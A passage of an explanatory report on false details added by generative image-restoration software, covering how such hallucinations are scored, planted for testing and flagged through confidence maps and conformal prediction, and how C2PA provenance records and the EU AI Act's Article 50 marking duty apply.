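Cars also process far more images than hospitals do. At 30 frames a second, software that adds a false object to one frame in a million would do so about once every nine hours of driving. The car can ignore an object that lasts for a single frame, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the software may repeat the same mistake in all of them.

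None of this evidence comes from deployed vehicles. Evidence from the road would have to show how often restoration changed what a car detected, whether its other sensors corrected the error, and whether the car braked or steered differently as a result. Manufacturers would have to save the original frames alongside the restored ones to produce it, at least for the seconds before a collision or sudden stop.

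## How added content is detected, measured and disclosed

People rarely have a better picture against which to check a doubtful detail in a restored one, because they would have used the better picture instead. To test detection software, developers need pictures whose false details are already known, but experts often disagree about which details are false, as did the two specialists who marked images for Kim and colleagues.

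Researchers can get test pictures either by degrading good photographs, restoring them and comparing the results with the originals, or by planting false details and recording where they put them.

### Scoring a picture against its original

*Hallucination Score* uses the first approach. Using the two-part definition described earlier, it penalises content that contradicts the input and content that looks wrong beside the original.

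The judge is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images. It receives the small input image, the enlarged output, the original image and a set of written criteria, and returns a score with a short explanation. A score of 1 means significant changes in meaning or jarring errors, and 5 means little or no hallucination. One output scored 1 because the enlargement added people and posters to the side of a train.

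To check GPT-4o's scores, the researchers asked 11 people to rate 276 enlarged images from three diffusion programs. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by about as much as the individual raters' scores did. Its scores also barely changed across six runs on the same 3,000 images. GPT-4o is therefore roughly as good a judge as one human rater, which is enough to compare programs over thousands of images but not to settle a dispute about a single image.

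| Program | Images scored 1 or 2 | Mean score | Mean score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin2SR (not generative) | 19% | 3.38 | Not applicable |
| StableSR (diffusion) | 25% | 3.36 | Not applicable |
| SeeSR (diffusion) | 38% | 2.99 | 3.85 |
| PASD (diffusion) | 57% | 2.54 | 3.74 |

Simple enlargement with a fixed formula, which only blurs, scored 4.67.

Standard quality measures were poor substitutes for the score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, mean squared error reached 0.25. MUSIQ, which rates a picture's quality without using the original, was at −0.23, so pictures with higher ratings tended to contain slightly more hallucination. The best substitutes reached up to 0.35. They compared the output with the original using CLIP and DINO, two networks that represent what a picture shows rather than its exact pixels.

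#### Training against the score

GPT-4o is too slow and expensive to guide training directly, so *Hallucination Score* used those networks instead. The researchers retrained SeeSR and PASD to maximise

*reward* = similarity of content to the original + *λ* × similarity of quality to the original

The second term discourages the program from blurring everything to avoid hallucinations, and *λ* sets its weight. The last column of the table shows the result with DINO. GPT-4o rated the retrained programs as hallucinating less, but their PSNR fell by 0.66 decibels for SeeSR and 1.03 for PASD, so their squared error rose by about 16 and 27 per cent.

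The usual scores can be misleading. When the researchers trained a variant of SeeSR for low squared error and high quality, its PSNR rose from 23.68 to 25.63 decibels and its MUSIQ rating from 68.67 to 75.0, but its hallucination score worsened from 2.99 to 1.61.

The researchers acknowledge that their method reduces only visually implausible hallucinations and that plausible ones may remain. These are the errors viewers are least likely to notice. The score also applies to a whole image, so it does not show which part is false.

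### Planting false details on purpose

Kim and colleagues' HalluGen makes pictures with false details in known places. It starts from a diffusion method of the kind described earlier, which at every step makes the image more realistic and then corrects it towards the measurements. HalluGen picks one to three small patches and interferes with the process there:

- **To contradict the input**, it reverses the correction inside the patch, so each step pushes the image away from the measurements.
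- **To stay consistent with the input**, it keeps the correction everywhere but also pushes the patch away from the original image, both in its pixels and in what a recognition network detects there.

The diffusion model repeatedly adjusts the picture back towards realistic anatomy, and HalluGen stops intervening near the end so that the patch blends in. A final check calculates how much the patch differs from the measurements and the original, and HalluGen repeats the process if the result is not the intended type.

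Kim and colleagues applied this to 1,450 good-quality brain scan images, which they first degraded to resemble the output of a cheap, low-field scanner. From each degraded image they made an ordinary restoration, an altered version that contradicts the input and an altered version that fits it, for a total of 4,350 images. Two experts tried to identify the altered versions and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But inside the altered patches, the overlap between the tissue types shown and the true ones fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

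The consistent fakes fitted the measurements slightly better than the ordinary restorations did (an average squared error of 0.003 within the patches, compared with 0.006), although their error against the true image was almost twice as large. A data consistency check would therefore have ranked the fakes above the ordinary restorations.

#### How existing measures performed

Kim and colleagues then tested whether common quality measures could distinguish the altered versions from the ordinary ones. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a measure gives a random altered image a worse score than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column uses 300 real, hand-labelled outputs from three restoration programs.

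| Measure | Contradicts the input | Fits the input | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The first three measures had the original image to compare with and still did little better than guessing, or worse. One reason is that they average over the whole picture. SHAFE, which Kim and colleagues designed, gives most weight to the patches that differ most from the original:

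*wᵢ* = exp(*δᵢ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*δⱼ*/*τ*)

Here *δᵢ* is the difference in patch *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight, and a smaller *τ* puts more weight on the worst patches. Suppose 99 of 100 patches differ from the original by 0.02 and one contains a false vessel and differs by 0.50. The plain average is 0.025, close to the 0.02 for an image without the false vessel. With *τ* set to 0.1, the patch with the false vessel gets 55 per cent of the weight and the score is 0.28.

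#### Detection without an original

Because SHAFE still needs the original image, Kim and colleagues trained a small network to detect planted details using only the restored image and the degraded input. It reached an AUC of 0.91 for details that contradict the input, 0.77 for details that fit it, and 0.73 on real outputs.

The input cannot expose an added detail that is consistent with it, so the score of 0.77 needs another explanation. The network may have learned which structures are unlikely in a brain, or it may have picked up traces left by HalluGen's interference. Only the first would help with other software. The lower score on real outputs suggests that some of what the network learned does not carry over to them. If a program returned true random samples of everything the input allows, even a perfect detector of this kind could estimate only how ambiguous the input was, not whether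 a given sample was right.

All these figures have two weaknesses. The "clean" images are diffusion restorations, so they may contain false details that nobody planted. People labeled the real outputs, and Kim and colleagues had found such human judgments unreliable.

### Showing several possible pictures

Even when software cannot identify which details are false, it can show which parts of a restored image are uncertain. The simplest way is to restore the same input several times and display the different results. If a guitar's headstock reads Fender in one version and Squier in the next, the viewer knows not to trust either.

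Repeated runs may miss rare possibilities. If the software draws one version of a detail 90 per cent of the time, five runs will all agree on that version 59 per cent of the time. If its training pictures never contained the alternative, further runs are unlikely to reveal it. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) makes this point about posterior sampling, which reflects the gaps in the measurements but not any mismatch between the training data and the scene. Separately trained networks can also all make the same mistake, because they share the same training data.

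### Confidence maps

A confidence map shows the uncertainty in an image as a single overlay. Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, want such maps so that hospitals can scan faster when it is safe. They cite a study of one type of scan in which all fourfold accelerated scans were good enough for general diagnosis, compared with 62 per cent of eightfold scans and 17 per cent of tenfold scans. A reliable check on each scan would let a hospital keep the good ones and repeat the rest.

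One method uses one network to reconstruct the scan and two more to estimate how far each pixel's true brightness could lie below and above the reconstructed value. The width of that range at each pixel gives a map of uncertainty. At fourfold acceleration, the map's correlation with the actual error averaged 0.91 for brains and 0.80 for knees, compared with 0.69 and 0.24 for a simpler method that predicts only the size of the error.

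These results are strong evidence that the map finds areas of generally poor quality, but weaker evidence that it would expose an invented blood vessel, because the two extra networks receive only the finished reconstruction. If two patients' reconstructions are identical but the vessel is real in only one patient, both get the same map. Brightness may also explain part of the correlation, because the method scales its ranges by each pixel's brightness and errors tend to be small where a scan is dark.

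Planet's confidence layer for satellite images has the same weakness. The lower bounds that Iagaru and colleagues computed do not remove it, because they measure how ambiguous a recording is rather than whether a particular detail is real.

### Conformal prediction

A network's estimates of its own errors can be inaccurate. *Conformal prediction* corrects the estimates by testing them on cases with known answers and widening the error ranges until they contain the true value at a chosen rate.

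Suppose software measures the width of lesions on fast scans and also gives an uncertainty for each measurement. A hospital has nine fast scans for which it knows the true widths. For each, it calculates

*score* = |measured width − true width| / stated uncertainty

A score of 2 means that the error was twice the stated uncertainty. Sorted from smallest to largest, the nine scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0. The hospital wants ranges that contain the true width at least 80 per cent of the time. With *n* calibration scans and an allowed miss rate *α*, the rule is to take the score in position

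*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

which is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 1.8. If the software then measures a new lesion as 12 millimetres with an uncertainty of 0.5, the range is 12 ± 1.8 × 0.5, or 11.1 to 12.9 millimetres.

The reasoning does not depend on how the software works. If the new scan comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The true width lies outside the range only if the new score exceeds 1.8, which puts it in ninth or tenth place and has a 2 in 10 chance of happening. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) uses this kind of calibration to decide when a scanner has collected enough data to stop.

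#### What the guarantee covers

The 80 per cent is an average over similar scans, not the probability that this patient's lesion is between 11.1 and 12.9 millimetres wide. The ranges can be badly wrong for a whole group of patients even when 80 per cent of all the ranges are correct.

Suppose a hospital calibrates for 90 per cent coverage and then scans 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare tumour. The ranges could contain the true value for 890 of the 950 patients without the tumour but only 10 of the 50 with it. The guarantee would still hold, because the total is 900. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that overall coverage does not imply coverage of subgroups. The nine calibration scans could also be unusually easy, which would make the ranges too narrow for every later patient.

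A guarantee that applies to pixels protects even less against a false detail. In a scan of 100,000 pixels, a guarantee that 90 per cent of pixels fall within their ranges allows 10,000 to fall outside them, and an invented blood vessel may cover only 50.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues calibrate their maps in a similar way. They report setting *α* to 90 per cent, but by their definition this would require the ranges to contain only 10 per cent of the true values. They presumably meant that the ranges should contain 90 per cent.

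#### A test on surgical video

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, applied the idea to enlarged images from inside the body. Their system covers doubtful areas with a mask, which is easier to act on than a map with many shades. It works in three steps:

1. A small network predicts the error at each pixel of the enlarged image.
2. The user decides how large an error counts as a failure. At the main setting, 22 decibels, a pixel fails if it is off by roughly 20 of the 255 brightness levels.
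3. The user also decides what share of failing pixels the mask may miss. Calibration on images with known originals then sets the cut-off above which the system masks a pixel.

| Images | Misses, 10% allowed | Misses, 5% allowed | Share of picture masked (10% → 5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery, enlarged 2× | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.7% → 4.0% |
| Robotic surgery, enlarged 4× | 9.6% | 4.6% | 4.0% → 5.4% |
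| Digestive tract examinations, enlarged 4× | 10.2% | 5.0% | 5.6% → 10.0% |

The measured rates are close to the targets, and the masks are small enough to leave most of the picture usable. In the published examples, they covered reflections, smoke and wrongly reconstructed blood vessels. A stricter standard requires larger masks. When an error of about 13 brightness levels counted as a failure and the mask could miss 5 per cent, the masks covered up to 19 per cent of the image on average.

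An earlier method, *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025), works with any generative model, even one available only as an online service. It limits the worst error in each image's trusted area. According to Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, this makes it so cautious that its masks covered almost the entire picture at the 22-decibel setting.

The guarantee pools failing pixels from all the images, so the missed ones could be concentrated in a single patient. The calibration also treats each pixel as a separate piece of evidence, although pixels from the same video resemble one another and those in the surgical tests came from only about ten videos. At the main setting, a false vessel that differs from the true tissue by fewer than 20 brightness levels would not count as a failure.

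#### When the data change

Conformal prediction depends on new images resembling the calibration images. In the example with the rare tumour, the hospital might become a specialist centre where half the patients have that tumour. If the ranges work as well as before for each group, they will contain the truth for only 57 per cent of patients, although neither the software nor the scanner has changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirmed in a test that a different mix of diagnoses is enough to break the guarantee. It advises hospitals that know their new mix in advance to reweight the calibration cases to match it.

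Changes in the images themselves can reduce coverage as much. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested standard conformal prediction on photographs with added noise, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage averaged 87 per cent with the mildest noise and 50 per cent with the strongest. The task was to name the object in the picture, so the figures may not apply to restoration, but the method relies on the same assumption in both tasks.

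Methods designed for such shifts kept coverage higher, although all of them got worse as the noise increased. They also need an estimate of how large the shift will be, and allowing for a large one makes their answers less specific. A hospital can recalibrate after it has collected cases from a new scanner, but that will not help the first patients scanned on it.

### Do viewers heed the warnings?

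A warning is useful only if people act on it. The available studies tested AI predictions, forecasts and maps rather than restored images, and their results are mixed.

In the most relevant study, five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI system's help. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports that the experts agreed with the system's wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, even though they could see its uncertainty scores. Explaining the uncertainty made them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the system had marked as uncertain. Such explanations do not help when the system is confident but wrong, as it would be with a convincing false lesion. Five people are also too few to establish how often experts ignore uncertainty scores.

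*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when AI advice came with confidence scores than when it came alone. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people changed their answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered more.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a study in which people took better precautions when weather maps showed a range of forecasts instead of a single one, with no loss of trust. With COVID-19 maps, trust rose as readers saw more forecasts, then levelled off and fell as the display became more complicated. A radiologist who has to compare ten versions of every scan might react the same way.

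Where the predicted error is high, software could show the unenhanced input instead of a sharp guess with a coloured overlay, so that viewers wouldn't have to notice a warning. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists scans with planted false lesions and comparing how many they accept as real with an overlay, with the unenhanced patch and with no warning.

### Signed edit histories

Disclosure tells viewers that software altered a picture, whether or not anyone knows which details are wrong.

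The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Companies usually present it to the public as Content Credentials. In outline:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and what the program did, such as taking the photograph, cropping it or editing it with AI. If the picture came from an earlier file, the record can refer to that file and its history.
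3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

If both checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since. The checks don't show whether the picture matches the scene. If the Auckland police had used an editor that follows the standard, the record could have shown that AI had altered their photograph, but not that the Squier logo was false. If a phone runs a generative model before it signs the picture, the signature will be valid even when the model has added false details.

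The record can also be incomplete, because a program that does not follow the standard adds no entry. Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many websites strip it when users upload a picture. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a photograph is either untouched or fake. Some systems add an invisible watermark that software can use to find a lost record.

For unrequested content, the most useful part of the history is the reference to the earlier file. An examiner who follows the original-image rule has to know which file is the original. If the history contains the original's hash, the examiner can confirm that the file supplied by a police force is the one the software received. But a picture can't be recreated from its hash, so someone still has to keep the original.

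### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires companies that provide AI systems for generating images, audio, video or text to add a machine-readable mark to the output, so that others can detect it as "AI-generated or manipulated" (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*).

Most of Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

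The duty has exceptions for tools that only assist with "standard editing" and for systems that do not "substantially alter" what the user put in. The summary by Paul, Weiss joins these two conditions with "or", so a system apparently has to meet only one of them.

#### Is a sharpened face exempt?

The argument for exemption is that sharpening is one of the most common photo edits. PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here*, an article for photographers, lists standard sharpening and noise reduction among the edits that need no mark. If "standard editing" is enough by itself for an exemption, a company could argue that its face restorer is a sharpening tool and that how much it changes the image is irrelevant.

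The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, seem to make that argument harder to make. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* summarises their exception as standard editing "that does not change substance or meaning". On this reading, what a tool does to the picture matters more than what the tool is called. Who a photograph shows is part of its meaning, so a restoration tool that turns Barack Obama into another man would not qualify for the exception.

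The second reading is more sensible, because the first would exempt almost any change that a company marketed as sharpening. But it may not prevail, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, as William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* noted about the draft guidelines.

Under that reading, mild sharpening of a clear portrait is very likely exempt, but rebuilding a face from 16×16 pixels very likely is not, since nearly all the visible detail comes from the software's prior. Many products can do both, depending on the picture a user uploads. The company has to design the marking before it sees that picture, and it can't measure how accurate the result is without the original, so the safest course is to mark every output.

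"Substantially" also needs a careful definition. A company might measure the change in pixels, but a small difference in pixels can completely change what a picture proves. HiFiC, for example, altered two digits of a printed number and left the rest of the photograph looking normal.

#### Where the mark would be missing

Article 50(2) also excludes systems used to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences, according to Paul, Weiss. Images produced by enhancement software made for police may therefore carry no mark, although an unnoticed false detail can do serious harm in a criminal case. Safeguards would have to come from police policy and the rules of evidence.

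Where the duty applies, the mark is meant for software to read and may be invisible to viewers. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to tell viewers. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. It doesn't require intent to deceive, so an enhanced still of a real shooting could meet the definition even if the person who posted it only wanted a clearer view.
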